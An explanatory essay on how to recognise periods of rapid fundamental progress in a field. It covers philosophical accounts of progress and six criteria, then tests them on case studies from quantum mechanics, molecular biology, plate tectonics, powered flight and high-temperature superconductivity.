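# How to judge whether a technical field is entering a period of rapid fundamental progress

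## What counts as rapid fundamental progress?

Rapid fundamental progress is a stretch of years in which a field advances much faster than before and changes its basic methods or explanations. The usual examples are physics in the 1920s, when quantum mechanics replaced the older theory of the atom, and molecular biology in the years after 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. For most of a field's history, progress is usually slower, as researchers refine existing methods and add results to accepted theories. Historians can usually date the fast periods once they are over, but it is less clear whether anyone can recognise one while it is happening. That question now matters to people who try to forecast artificial intelligence (AI).

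### Output, productivity and depth

People who call a field fast-moving may mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others. They may mean that it produces a lot of papers, patents or better devices, that it produces a lot for the people and money it uses, or that its practitioners work or explain things differently than they did ten years ago.

Suppose a hundred researchers work on batteries, and together they raise the energy that a kilogram of battery stores by 3 percent a year. The field then grows to two hundred researchers, and the yearly gain rises to 6 percent. A chart of battery performance bends upwards, but each researcher still accounts for 0.03 percentage points of improvement a year. Research productivity is the growth rate of a field's output divided by its research effort (researchers, money, equipment and, in AI, computing power), and here it hasn't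 changed. If the field had needed four hundred researchers to reach 6 percent, productivity would have halved, and the chart would look the same. If the original hundred had reached 6 percent alone, because one of them found a better way to make electrodes, productivity would have doubled. Even then, the progress might not be fundamental, because the batteries might be better made but use the same chemistry.

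For science as a whole, measured productivity depends heavily on whether papers are divided by researchers or by spending. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) compares the number of papers in a large journal index with the number of university researchers and university research spending in 47 countries. Between 2000 and 2021, yearly papers and spending both roughly tripled, while the number of researchers doubled. Papers per researcher rose 65 percent, from 2.0 to 3.3 a year, though the rise levelled off after 2015. Papers per unit of spending hardly rose over the whole period and have stayed about the same since 2003 or 2004. Papers per researcher is a cruder ratio than the one in the battery example, but that one also needs a divisor. Neither papers per researcher nor papers per unit of spending measures whether the papers changed anyone's explanations. Derek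 de Solla Price, who pioneered this kind of counting in the 1960s, remarked sardonically that making an easy measurement is more convenient than finding out what one has measured, after which "one uses the numbers as one pleases" (quoted in Tijssen et al.).

Output and productivity can also diverge for decades. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in the United States has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, even though American technology kept advancing over that period.

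### What philosophers mean by progress

Calling a change progress means judging the later state to be better than the earlier one by some standard (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Progress*, 2002). Philosophers have proposed several standards, four of which give an observer something definite to look for.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) divides the life of a field into phases, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* summarizes. In normal science, researchers agree on their concepts, which problems are worth posing and which past solutions serve as models. Their work produces anomalies, which are results that the accepted theory cannot handle. Researchers can ignore most of these or explain them in time. A few persist, and if they are severe enough, the field enters a crisis in which people question its foundations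 and try alternatives. A revolution has occurred only when the field settles on a new consensus. Kuhn thinks revolutions can be progressive, as normal science can, because the new theory keeps much of the old one's ability to solve problems, though the field stops considering some problems that the old theory had solved.

An observer who follows Kuhn looks for persistent anomalies, open disputes about foundations and then convergence. These signs are hard to interpret as events unfold, because a crisis can end with the field setting the problem aside and resuming its work, and a revolution can be confirmed only at the end. Kuhn's scheme also concerns the depth of change rather than its speed, and a revolution can be slower than normal science.

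Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes, each made up of a hard core of assumptions that its adherents protect and surrounding auxiliary hypotheses that they are willing to adjust. A programme is progressive if it predicts new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its theorists only patch it to fit facts already known. His main example in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) is Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. One can apply this test to a field by keeping a dated list of what its theories predicted before anyone had looked, and checking it later.

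Larry Laudan defined progress as an increase in problem-solving effectiveness. A theory's effectiveness is the number of empirical problems it solves, weighted by importance, minus the weighted anomalies and conceptual difficulties it leaves or creates. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, gives the example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which explained why hydrogen gives off light only at certain fixed wavelengths, something Ernest Rutherford's earlier theory could not explain. An observer using this definition would track what happens to the problems that specialists already recognised as open. The weak point is counting the problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when Newton's mechanics gives the orbit of Mars, one can count this as a single problem solved or as infinitely many, one for each moment at which somebody might ask where Mars is.

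Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when knowledge accumulates, and that scientists know a claim only if they believe it, the evidence justifies it and it is true. He objects to Laudan that, without a requirement of truth, false solutions to imaginary problems would count as progress. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and a theory of how it does so would not have been progress, even if it satisfied Oresme. Laudan argued that nobody can apply a standard that requires truth, because nobody can inspect truth directly. In practice, an observer who follows Bird has to judge justification by looking at which claims have survived independent checks and which ones other researchers now build on without argument.

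For somebody watching a field, these four definitions work better as separate measures than as rivals, which is how philosophers mostly present them. In *What drives the growth of black holes*, Alexander, Hickox and colleagues (2025), a group of astronomers and philosophers, use two of them this way. They observe that discovering another planet around another star adds knowledge without solving much of a problem, whereas Paul Dirac's delta function, a mathematical device, solved problems without adding a fact about the world. None of the four definitions measures how fast progress is happening, though Laudan came nearest when he suggested that researchers may reasonably pursue whichever tradition is solving problems at the highest rate.

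### Six criteria

No established standard exists for deciding whether a field is in a period of rapid fundamental progress. Even for measuring scientific advance in general, *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) leaves a multidimensional framework to future work, perhaps by a committee of experts from different disciplines. The six criteria below combine ideas from the philosophical accounts, economists' work on research and participants' recollections of past periods, and someone else might have chosen fewer or more.

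1. Speed: the trend steepens and stays steeper, on a measure that has itself stayed the same.
2. Return on effort: output grows faster than the researchers, money and equipment that go in.
3. Depth: old problems fall, or the field's explanations or basic methods change.
4. Breadth: one method or idea works on many problems, including some that its inventors did not have in mind.
5. Accessibility: newcomers and ordinary researchers make major contributions, as well as the established leaders.
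6. Persistence: advances keep coming after the first.

These are not equally important. Speed and depth are part of the definition, so a field that lacks either is not in a period of rapid fundamental progress. Persistence distinguishes such a period from a false start, a burst of results and excitement that did not lead to lasting fundamental progress.

The other three criteria are closer to symptoms. A field can fail the return-on-effort criterion and still change fundamentally, but its pace then depends on a rising budget. Accessibility is on the list largely because of Dirac's remark that second-rate physicists could do first-rate work in the 1920s, and it is the easiest criterion to find an exception to. For example, Alexander and colleagues credit the first detection of gravitational waves with transforming the whole of physics, but that detection required observatories that no newcomer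 could have built.

Depth, as defined above, includes new methods and instruments, which some philosophers would exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as promoting the progress of knowledge without being part of it. That distinction is sensible in the theory of knowledge, but in engineering the method is often what changes, so excluding methods would leave out much of what an observer wants to know.

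### Judging before the end

Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, distinguishes two ways of judging whether a line of research deserves effort. One can judge beforehand, on expectation, or afterwards, with the results in view. The same distinction applies to whole fields, and much of what makes the later judgement easier is simply that time has removed the mistakes. Phlogiston once organised the study of burning, and caloric, a supposed fluid, the study of heat. Alexander and colleagues list both among cases of apparent progress that a later revolution made irrelevant. A careful observer in the middle of either period could have ticked the box for depth. (Hindsight has its own vice, which Fischer mentions: one marks past work by present standards.)

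Some criteria can be judged sooner than others. An observer can estimate speed and return on effort within a few years, if somebody has kept records, and can see fairly early who is making the contributions. Persistence takes longer to judge, and so does the kind of confirmation Lakatos wanted. *Science as Successful Prediction* splits his test into two parts. One can tell at once by logic whether a theory predicts more than its predecessor, but checking whether the extra predictions are true "may take an indefinite time". Lakatos accepted that his method therefore offers no "instant rationality" and that a young programme may need decades before it becomes progressive. Rates also depend on the interval one picks. A field that looks explosive over the last two years may look ordinary over the last twenty, and nothing in the data shows which interval is right.

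Forecasters still want an early verdict, because they usually predict a field's progress by extending its past trend. Suppose a field has halved its error rate once a decade. Extending that trend predicts half of today's error rate in ten years. If the field has just begun halving its error rate every two years and keeps up that pace, the rate will instead be one thirty-second of today's, and the forecast will be too high by a factor of sixteen. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worried about a milder version of this error, in which experts asked for an offhand forecast might project a field's past pace without accounting for how many people have since joined it. Mistaking a brief speedup for a lasting one is an equally serious error, because the forecast then predicts too much progress.

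### Whether progress can be measured at all

Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler (2017), in *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility*, believe that science is advancing fast, but they know of no feasible way to measure its progress quantitatively, either as a whole or in a single field. Showing that even a tenth of one year's publications were valid, important and useful would require sifting some two million papers for 200,000 candidates and then studying those in detail. The result would still be premature, because the worth of a contribution often takes many years to show, and any measure would differ from one discipline to the next.

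Alexander and colleagues add that discoveries are hard to count. The outcome of one experiment can be described as one discovery or fifty, depending on how finely one divides it, and a single conceptual revolution may amount to more progress than a thousand small findings. Citations do not help much either. They show that a paper influenced other scientists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists can move in the wrong direction.

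This seems right as an objection to a grand total of progress, and the rough figure that Shiffrin and colleagues offer instead supports their point. They estimate that if a tenth of the roughly 6,000 presentations at the yearly neuroscience meeting were valid and important, that one subfield would produce between one and two such results a day. But the figure is large because the meeting is large. It measures output, depends on a guessed percentage, and cannot show whether neuroscience is moving faster than it did twenty years ago.

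Alexander and colleagues use what they call a "know it when you see it" approach rather than a metric. Specialists compare the present state of black-hole research, question by question, with a review that two of them published in 2012, and record where the field has moved and where it has not. The fixed baseline is the design's strength, because nobody can quietly revise what the field knew in 2012. Its weakness is that the judges work in the field and may well find its last ten years more exciting than an outsider would.

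To judge whether a field has begun to move faster, one can hold one measure fixed and compare the field with its own past. This requires no total, and it avoids both the two million papers and the differences between disciplines. It supports a limited claim, such as that the yearly gain on this measure has tripled, research effort has doubled, and certain long-standing problems have been solved. The claim must stay open to revision, because there is still a delay before anyone knows how much a result matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between saying that a step *is* progressive and saying that it *seems* progressive on the available evidence, and uses the word "indicator" only for whatever helps establish the latter. Several indicators that agree, and that do not all draw on the same data, can give good grounds for saying that a step seems progressive, though it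 may be progressive for years before anyone can know that it is.

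## What did past periods of rapid progress look like?

Quantum mechanics, molecular biology and plate tectonics each changed what a whole field believed within a few years, and each left enough dated papers to trace the change closely. Powered flight is a useful fourth case because aircraft improved quickly for years before designers had a usable theory of wings.

### Quantum mechanics, 1925 to 1928

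Much of the evidence against classical physics was old by the time quantum mechanics arrived. In 1900 Max Planck explained the light given off by hot bodies by assuming that matter exchanges energy only in fixed portions, or quanta. Experiments over the next two decades added more results that classical physics could not explain, including Arthur Compton's finding in 1923 that X-rays bounce off electrons much as particles would. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom kept the orbits of classical mechanics but allowed electrons to occupy only some of them. El'yashevich (1977), in *From the origin of quantum concepts to the establishment of quantum mechanics*, calls such models a significant step forward, but internally contradictory and unable to explain all the measured properties of atoms. They worked for hydrogen, which has one electron, but Gottfried (2003), in *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery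 of Quantum Mechanics*, writes that the old theory failed totally for helium, which has two. An observer looking for Kuhn's persistent anomalies would have found plenty in both 1914 and 1924, so the anomalies did not help predict when the new theory would arrive.

In June 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up on describing electron orbits, which nobody could observe. He replaced an electron's position with an array of numbers, one for each possible jump between two energy levels n and m, each oscillating at the frequency of the light that goes with that jump. When two such arrays, A and B, are multiplied, the entry for n and m is the sum of A(n,k) × B(k,m) over every level k. The result depends on the order of multiplication, which Heisenberg thought was a flaw that somebody would have to fix.

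Paul Dirac, a research student in Cambridge, received the proofs of Heisenberg's paper around the end of August and decided that its supposed flaw, that AB and BA could differ, was the main point. He proposed that AB − BA = iħ{A, B}. Here i is the square root of −1, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and {A, B} is the Poisson bracket, an expression used in nineteenth-century mechanics to calculate how quantities change over time. Max Born and Pascual Jordan in Göttingen had reached much the same results some weeks earlier. Physicists now had a recipe for turning a problem in classical mechanics into a quantum one.

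The table gives the main results, with the month in which each author submitted or presented the work.

| Date | Author and age | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 1925 | Heisenberg, 23 | Arrays of numbers in place of orbits |
| September 1925 | Born, 42, and Jordan, 22 | A consistent mathematical form, matrix mechanics |
| November 1925 | Dirac, 23 | The same equations from the Poisson bracket |
| January 1926 | Wolfgang Pauli, 25 | The hydrogen spectrum from matrix mechanics |
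| January 1926 | Erwin Schrödinger, 38 | Wave mechanics, and the hydrogen spectrum again |
| June 1926 | Born, 43 | Schrödinger's waves give probabilities |
| July 1926 | Heisenberg, 24 | The helium spectrum |
| August 1926 | Dirac, 24 | General rules for identical particles |
| February 1927 | Dirac, 24 | A quantum theory of how atoms emit and absorb light |
| March 1927 | Heisenberg, 25 | The uncertainty relations |
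| January 1928 | Dirac, 25 | An equation for the electron that agrees with special relativity |

Schrödinger's wave mechanics looked at first like a rival to Heisenberg's matrix mechanics. Between March and June 1926, Schrödinger, Pauli and Carl Eckart each partly showed that the two theories agree, and Heisenberg-Gesellschaft's *The Development of Quantum Mechanics 1925–1927* credits Jordan and Dirac with the complete proof that December. Heisenberg and Dirac had disliked wave mechanics because it seemed to bring back classical pictures. But by the summer of 1926, according to Gottfried, both were using it because they needed it for atoms with more than one electron.

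*Chronological Bibliography of Quantum Mechanics* (Ptak, 2012) reprints El'yashevich's list of papers with their submission dates. The list has 7 papers on the new theory by 6 authors for the second half of 1925, 33 papers by 20 authors for the first half of 1926, and 65 papers by 47 authors for the second half. Papers per author hardly changed (1.2, 1.7 and 1.4), so nearly all the growth came from more people joining in. The counts depend on the compiler. An abstract on the UBC Chemistry website, for a talk on the theory's history, gives a total of more than 200 publications within 18 months of Heisenberg's first paper, about twice as many as El'yashevich lists for almost the same period.

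The return on effort was probably still high, because these papers solved problems that had remained unsolved despite years of work. Increased funding does not explain the change either, at least in Germany. According to *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* (2022), a chapter on how historians have explained the quantum revolution, German physicists worked in laboratories that the Empire had built before the First World War, and a new emergency fund only partly replaced the research support they had lost.

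In lectures he gave in New Zealand in the mid-1970s, Dirac described the work of the 1920s as a game in which anyone who solved a small problem could write a paper about it, so it was easy for "any second-rate physicist to do first-rate work". He said there had been no such glorious time since. Most authors in UBC Chemistry's count were under 30 and had no permanent post, which supports his remark, at least for newcomers. El'yashevich's list includes examples of these small problems. Lucy Mensing applied the theory to rotating and vibrating molecules in March 1926, and in August Jane Dewey calculated the brightness of helium's spectral lines in an electric field.

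The remark is, however, a recollection, made some fifty years after the events by one of the ablest people involved. *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* warns that the participants' later memories often contradicted their own letters and manuscripts. The remark also fits some of the work much better than the rest. Of the inventors of quantum mechanics, Gottfried credits only Louis de Broglie, Heisenberg, Schrödinger and Dirac with successful leaps that did not follow from what came before, and he says most physicists found Dirac's general formulation formidably abstract. The second-rate physicists did well because a few first-rate ones had given them a method, and Schrödinger's equation was especially helpful. Friedrich Hund, who took part, later wrote that it suited the mathematics physicists already knew (quoted in Joas 2025, *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics*).

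An observer at the end of 1925 would have had little evidence by which to judge quantum mechanics: seven papers, a strange kind of multiplication and no published spectrum for any real atom. Even good physicists could do without the new theory. In March 1926 Enrico Fermi derived the statistics of a gas whose particles obey Pauli's exclusion principle, the rule that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. Joas points out that he did so without using or mentioning quantum mechanics. The two calculations of the hydrogen spectrum that January were impressive, but Bohr's theory had already accounted for hydrogen. Heisenberg's successful calculation for helium in July 1926 was stronger evidence, because it solved a problem that specialists had long recognised as open and that the old theory had failed to solve.

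Other physicists noticed the work quickly. Small's *Recapturing Physics in the 1920s Through Citation Analysis* used an index of about 21,000 papers from sixteen physics journals and found that citations of Heisenberg's first paper peaked the year after it appeared. The two follow-up papers from Göttingen were cited most in the year they were published. But an observer ranking papers by citations would also have picked out a paper by Raymond Birge and Hertha Sponer on a method for finding the energy needed to break up a molecule. It was cited more over the decade than either of the Göttingen follow-ups, yet none of the physicists Small asked admitted to knowing it.

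Observers at the time could also have noticed simultaneous discoveries. Born and Jordan produced results that overlapped with Dirac's in 1925, as did Fermi and Heisenberg in 1926, and Jordan again that December. When several people reach the same result within weeks, it suggests that the problem has become much easier. Open quarrels were a poor indicator of the pace of progress. *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* describes the physicists' infighting as almost unprecedented in the history of science, and this infighting continued while they were making their fastest progress.

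In October 1927 Born and Heisenberg told a conference in Brussels that quantum mechanics was a "closed theory", whose basic assumptions were no longer open to modification. Many of their colleagues disagreed and, according to Joas, expected another theoretical upheaval soon. They looked for it by applying the theory to new problems. The upheaval did not come, but the theory turned out to explain an unusually wide range of phenomena. Heisenberg had explained helium with an effect he called resonance, which has no counterpart in classical physics. Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the same idea in 1927 to explain how two hydrogen atoms bond, and in 1928 Heisenberg used it to explain why iron is magnetic. George Gamow explained in 1928 how some atomic nuclei decay, and others worked out how electrons behave in metals.

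The end of the period can reasonably be dated to 1928 for the foundations, but applications to solids and nuclei kept coming through the early 1930s. Dirac's theory of light and electrons gave infinite answers for many quantities. *Paul Dirac, a man apart* (Farmelo, 2009) dates a fully robust version to the early 1950s, when a younger generation had found a systematic way to remove the infinities. Farmelo also reports that the Nobel committee waited until the theory had enough experimental support. Heisenberg, Schrödinger and Dirac received their prizes in November 1933, after experimenters had found the antielectron that Dirac's equation predicted.

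### Molecular biology, 1953 to 1966

Molecular biology began much more slowly. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that DNA could carry a heritable trait from one strain of bacteria to another, but many biologists still expected genes to be made of protein. Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase added evidence for DNA in 1952, using viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists were also getting new instruments, mostly from physics and chemistry. X-ray pictures showed the regular structure of large molecules, ultracentrifuges separated molecules by weight or density, and after the Second World War nuclear reactors supplied radioactive isotopes for labeling them.

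Some physicists also moved into biology. Max Delbrück earned his doctorate in theoretical physics at Göttingen before turning to bacterial viruses, which he chose because they were simple and multiplied quickly. Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* (1944), which treated the gene as a problem for physics, drew in others. Francis Crick had worked on naval mines during the war, and Maurice Wilkins on the atomic bomb.

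Francis Crick was 36 and James Watson 25 when they published the double helix in April 1953, relying on X-ray evidence from Rosalind Franklin, Raymond Gosling and Maurice Wilkins. In their model, DNA has two strands, and the four chemical bases along them pair up in a fixed way: adenine with thymine, and guanine with cytosine. Each strand therefore determines the other. The structure suggested, but did not prove, that a cell copies its genes by separating the strands and building a new partner for each, and that the order of the bases carries the instructions for making proteins.

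Two years later both questions were still open. In 1954 Delbrück objected that two intertwined strands would be very hard to pull apart, and he proposed a different way of copying them. That same year the physicist Gamow suggested a code in which amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, fit directly into gaps along the DNA. His mechanism was wrong, but he had seen that there must be a code. An observer in 1955 could have ticked the depth criterion only by trusting the model, and would have had no good reason to tick the speed criterion.

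In 1958, Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl, both 28, settled how DNA is copied. They grew bacteria for many generations on a heavy form of nitrogen, so that all their DNA was heavy, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. After each generation they spun the DNA in a salt solution, where it came to rest at a level that depended on its density. After one generation, all the DNA was halfway between heavy and light, which ruled out the original double helix staying whole. After two generations, half the DNA was still at this intermediate density and the rest was light. Watson and Crick's scheme predicts this result, whereas Delbrück's, in which the old material is scattered through all the new strands, predicts a single band that gets lighter each generation.

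Most of the other big results came in 1961. Sydney Brenner, François Jacob and Meselson showed that when a virus infects a bacterium, the cell's existing protein-making machinery starts making proteins from a new, short-lived RNA, which they called messenger RNA. This RNA carries a copy of the gene's sequence to that machinery. The remaining problem was how the sequence of bases codes for amino acids. There are four bases and twenty amino acids, so two-base words give too few combinations (4 × 4 = 16) and three-base words give more than enough (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). Theorists had spent years trying to guess the rest of the code.

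Marshall Nirenberg, 34, and Heinrich Matthaei, 32, tried the experiment at the US National Institutes of Health. They were not part of the circle around Watson and Crick. They made an RNA with only one base, uracil, and added it to a cell-free extract of bacteria. The extract produced a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine, so a run of uracils must stand for phenylalanine. When Nirenberg first presented the result in Moscow that August, hardly anyone came, but Crick heard about the result and arranged for him to repeat the talk to a large audience.

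Progress was very fast after that because other laboratories could extend the method to other artificial RNAs. Late in 1961 Crick, Brenner and colleagues produced strong genetic evidence that the code has three-letter words, and in 1964 Nirenberg and Philip Leder found a way to test the words one at a time. By 1966 researchers had worked out the meaning of nearly all 64 words. The first word had come eight years after the double helix, and almost all the others took only about five more.

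The return on effort is hard to judge. Spending on American medical research grew several times over in these years, but most of it went to other work, and the decisive experiments were small. The results applied broadly across living things, since bacteria, plants and animals turned out to use almost the same code, but medical uses came much later. The period ended largely because researchers had answered its main question. Crick and Brenner turned to other problems, such as how embryos develop, and Gunther Stent, who had worked on bacterial viruses himself, said the subject was essentially finished. In the early 1970s, new methods for cutting and joining DNA revived the field.

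### Plate tectonics, 1962 to 1968

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart. Most geologists, particularly in the United States, rejected the idea, partly because nobody could explain what would push a continent through the ocean floor. The evidence that changed their minds came mostly from the sea, and much of it was a by-product of military work. Navies paid for echo sounders and magnetometers to map the seabed and find submarines, and governments paid for a worldwide network of seismographs to detect nuclear tests. By the early 1960s researchers had mapped a chain of underwater mountains running through the oceans and found a puzzling pattern of stripes in the magnetism of the Pacific floor.

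Harry Hess of Princeton had kept his ship's echo sounder running in the Pacific during the war. In 1962, when he was 56, he published an explanation of the mountains in a paper he called an essay in "geopoetry". New seafloor forms at the ridges, moves away on both sides and sinks back into the Earth at the deep ocean trenches. Continents move with the seafloor, so nothing has to push them through it.

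In 1963 Fred Vine, a 24-year-old research student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews, 32, used Hess's idea that the seafloor spreads from ridges to explain its magnetic stripes. Lava takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses from time to time. If the seafloor is spreading, each side of a ridge should therefore carry stripes of alternating magnetism. A stripe's width is the spreading speed times the time between two reversals. At two centimetres a year on each side, a million years between reversals would leave a stripe 20 kilometres wide on each side.

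Few people took much notice of Vine and Matthews's idea. The dates of the reversals were still rough, and the available surveys did not show the pattern clearly. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently, and two journals rejected his paper. An observer in 1964 would have seen some clever speculation and very little progress in the field. But Vine and Matthews had made a prediction that better data could prove wrong, and by Lakatos's test it deserved more weight than most of the field gave it.

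Tuzo Wilson, a Canadian geophysicist, made another prediction in 1965. In many places a break in the seafloor cuts across a ridge and seems to have shifted one part of the ridge sideways. Wilson argued that if the seafloor is spreading, the rock on the two sides of the break, between the two parts of the ridge, must be sliding in the opposite direction from the one the shift suggests. Lynn Sykes checked this with records from the new seismographs and found that Wilson was right.

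The decisive year was 1966. A magnetic profile from the research ship *Eltanin*, taken across a ridge in the South Pacific, was almost the same on both sides. Its stripes also matched the magnetic reversals that other researchers had dated in lava on land and found in seabed sediment cores, although these three kinds of evidence could easily have disagreed.

The last step was to describe the movements of all the pieces with one theory. On a sphere, any movement of a rigid piece is a rotation about some axis through the centre. The speed at which two pieces separate at a given point is therefore v = ωR sin θ, where ω is the rate of rotation, R is the Earth's radius and θ is the angle between that point and the pole of the rotation. Dan McKenzie, 25, and Robert Parker showed in 1967 that earthquakes around the North Pacific were consistent with such rotations. Jason Morgan, 32, had presented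 much the same theory at a meeting that spring. He published it in 1968, having checked it against the breaks in the seafloor and the measured rates of spreading. Geologists had explained these movements region by region, but could now describe them with a few numbers for each pair of plates.

Opinion on continental drift changed fastest among people who worked with the new data. Most marine geophysicists accepted the theory between 1966 and 1968, including many who had opposed it. Geologists who worked on land often took until the early 1970s, because it was less obvious what the theory meant for the rocks they studied. Leading geologists in the Soviet Union held out longer, and Harold Jeffreys, one of Britain's best-known geophysicists, never accepted it. A poll of all geologists in 1967 would have given a much more cautious answer than a poll of the people measuring the seafloor.

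Newcomers could do only some of the work. They could not have sent out a ship, and the surveys and seismographs cost far more than anything the physicists of 1925 had needed. But Vine, McKenzie and Morgan made their contributions at a desk, with data that others had collected. The rapid progress was over by about 1968. Geologists then spent years applying the theory to mountains, volcanoes and ore deposits, while still arguing about what drives the plates.

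### Powered flight, from 1903

Engineers can often see rapid progress in a single number, such as how long an aeroplane can stay in the air. On 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds. In October 1905 Wilbur flew for about 39 minutes, forty times as long. By the end of 1908 his longest flight had lasted two hours and twenty minutes. Others were soon flying too, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in 1909. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic nonstop in 1919.

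The Wrights built on the gliders of Otto Lilienthal and others, and on petrol engines that had become light enough to carry. In 1901, after their own gliders performed poorly, they built a small wind tunnel and tested some two hundred wing shapes. They also worked out how to control an aircraft in all three directions, which many of their rivals had neglected. They had little theory of lift. Mathematicians had worked out the basic connection between lift and the flow of air around a wing by 1906, but designers got a practical theory for real wings only around the end of the First World War, from Ludwig Prandtl's group in Göttingen. By then aircraft had been improving for about fifteen years, and the fundamental progress in this case had come from a new method of building and controlling machines.

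People could in principle have recognised this period at the time, since the record for time in the air had risen forty-fold in under two years, but most of those who might have done so did not know the figures. The brothers feared that others would copy them, so they gave few demonstrations and did not fly at all from late 1905 until the spring of 1908. In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted their claims. The doubts disappeared within days of Wilbur's first public flights in France in August 1908. The period has no clear end. Propeller aircraft kept improving until jets began to replace them in the 1940s, though by then governments and companies were spending far more on them than the brothers could have.

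### The four cases against the six criteria

| Criterion | Quantum mechanics | Molecular biology | Plate tectonics | Powered flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast within a year | Slow until 1958, very fast from 1961 | Slow until 1966, then fast | Fast from the start, but largely out of sight until 1908 |
| Return on effort | Probably high | Unclear, because budgets were rising | Unclear, because the data were expensive | High at first, lower once large budgets arrived |
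| Depth | New basic theory | New explanation of heredity | New explanation of the Earth's surface | New method, with the theory later |
| Breadth | Very wide by 1928 | Wide across living things, few uses at first | Wide across the Earth sciences | Narrow in science, wide in use |
| Accessibility | High for applications, low for foundations | Fairly high | High for ideas, low for collecting data | High at first |
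| Persistence | Foundations to 1928, applications for longer | Thirteen years, then a new start in the 1970s | About six years, then steady application | Decades |

The cases differ most in speed, which is a problem because speed is part of the definition. Requiring a visibly faster pace within two years of the founding paper would have identified quantum mechanics and, with access to the Wrights' records, powered flight, but it would have missed molecular biology and plate tectonics. In those two fields, the pace picked up only after somebody found a good way to test the founding idea. The better early sign there was a definite prediction that existing or foreseeable instruments could check.

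All four cases do well on depth and persistence, but they were chosen because they succeeded, so they cannot show which signs are reliable. Even if many newcomers had entered every field that was later transformed, an observer would still need to know how often this happens in fields where little follows. For example, physicists took up high-temperature superconductors in 1987 at least as eagerly as they had taken up quantum mechanics in 1926.

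## Which bursts misled observers, and which periods were missed?

The burst of progress in superconductivity around 1987 followed a real discovery but soon ended. An observer at the time who knew the history of quantum mechanics might well have expected superconductivity to repeat it, because a surprising result had broken an accepted limit, many laboratories had dropped other work to follow it up, and new records came within months. Other bursts of the last century had even less substance, and some resulted from dirty glassware or faulty measurements.

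### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below its critical temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the first superconductor, mercury, in 1911. Its critical temperature is 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, while room temperature is about 295 K. The record rose slowly with other materials, to 23.2 K by 1974.

In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how superconductivity works. An electron moving through a crystal pulls the nearby atoms slightly towards it, which attracts a second electron, and the two form a pair. Paired electrons flow without resistance until heat breaks them up. In its simplest form, the theory gives the critical temperature as 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ), where Θ is a temperature that depends on how fast the atoms vibrate and λ is the strength of the attraction. If Θ is 300 K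 and λ is 0.4, the critical temperature is 28 K. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) recounts that physicists took the theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. That limit came from estimates of how large Θ and λ could be in a real material, not from the formula itself, so anyone who asked where it came from would have had reason to trust it less.

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found superconductivity at about 35 K in a copper oxide ceramic. Early the next year, groups in Houston and Alabama reached 93 K with a related ceramic. That was above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, so researchers could use liquid nitrogen as the coolant instead of liquid helium, which is much more expensive. In March 1987 some two thousand physicists crowded into a session in New York that went on until after three in the morning. By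 1988 the record was about 125 K.

The size of the jump depends on how one calculates the earlier trend. From 1911 to the start of 1986, the record rose by 19 K, or about 0.25 K a year. At that pace, going from 23.2 K to 93 K would have taken about 275 years. AI Impacts, a group that studies past trends in technology, gives only 140 years for the 93 K material in *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, because it counts the step to 35 K as a separate jump and also includes that step in the old trend, which raises the old pace to 0.41 K a year. Both figures are defensible, and the jump is very large by either.

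Neither figure would have helped anyone predict what came next. The record rose by about 90 K between 1986 and 1988, and an observer who extended that trend would have expected room-temperature superconductors by about 1992. Instead, the record at ordinary pressure reached 133 K in 1993 and stayed there for more than thirty years. In March 2026, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues reported 151 K in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. They squeezed the 1993 material to more than a hundred thousand times atmospheric pressure, which raises its critical temperature, then cooled it to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure. The material kept most of the gain. According to Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, the samples were less than a tenth of a millimetre across and lasted at least three days at 77 K,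 but lost some of the improvement when heated above 200 K. Even if this record counts in full, the pace since 1993 has been about half a kelvin a year, much closer to the pace before 1986 than to that of 1987.

In 2019, a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen superconducted at 260 K under nearly two million atmospheres of pressure. Most physicists explain such compounds with the 1957 mechanism, which can work at these temperatures because hydrogen atoms are light and vibrate fast, making Θ large. So the supposed 30 K limit was wrong even for the kind of superconductor it was meant for.

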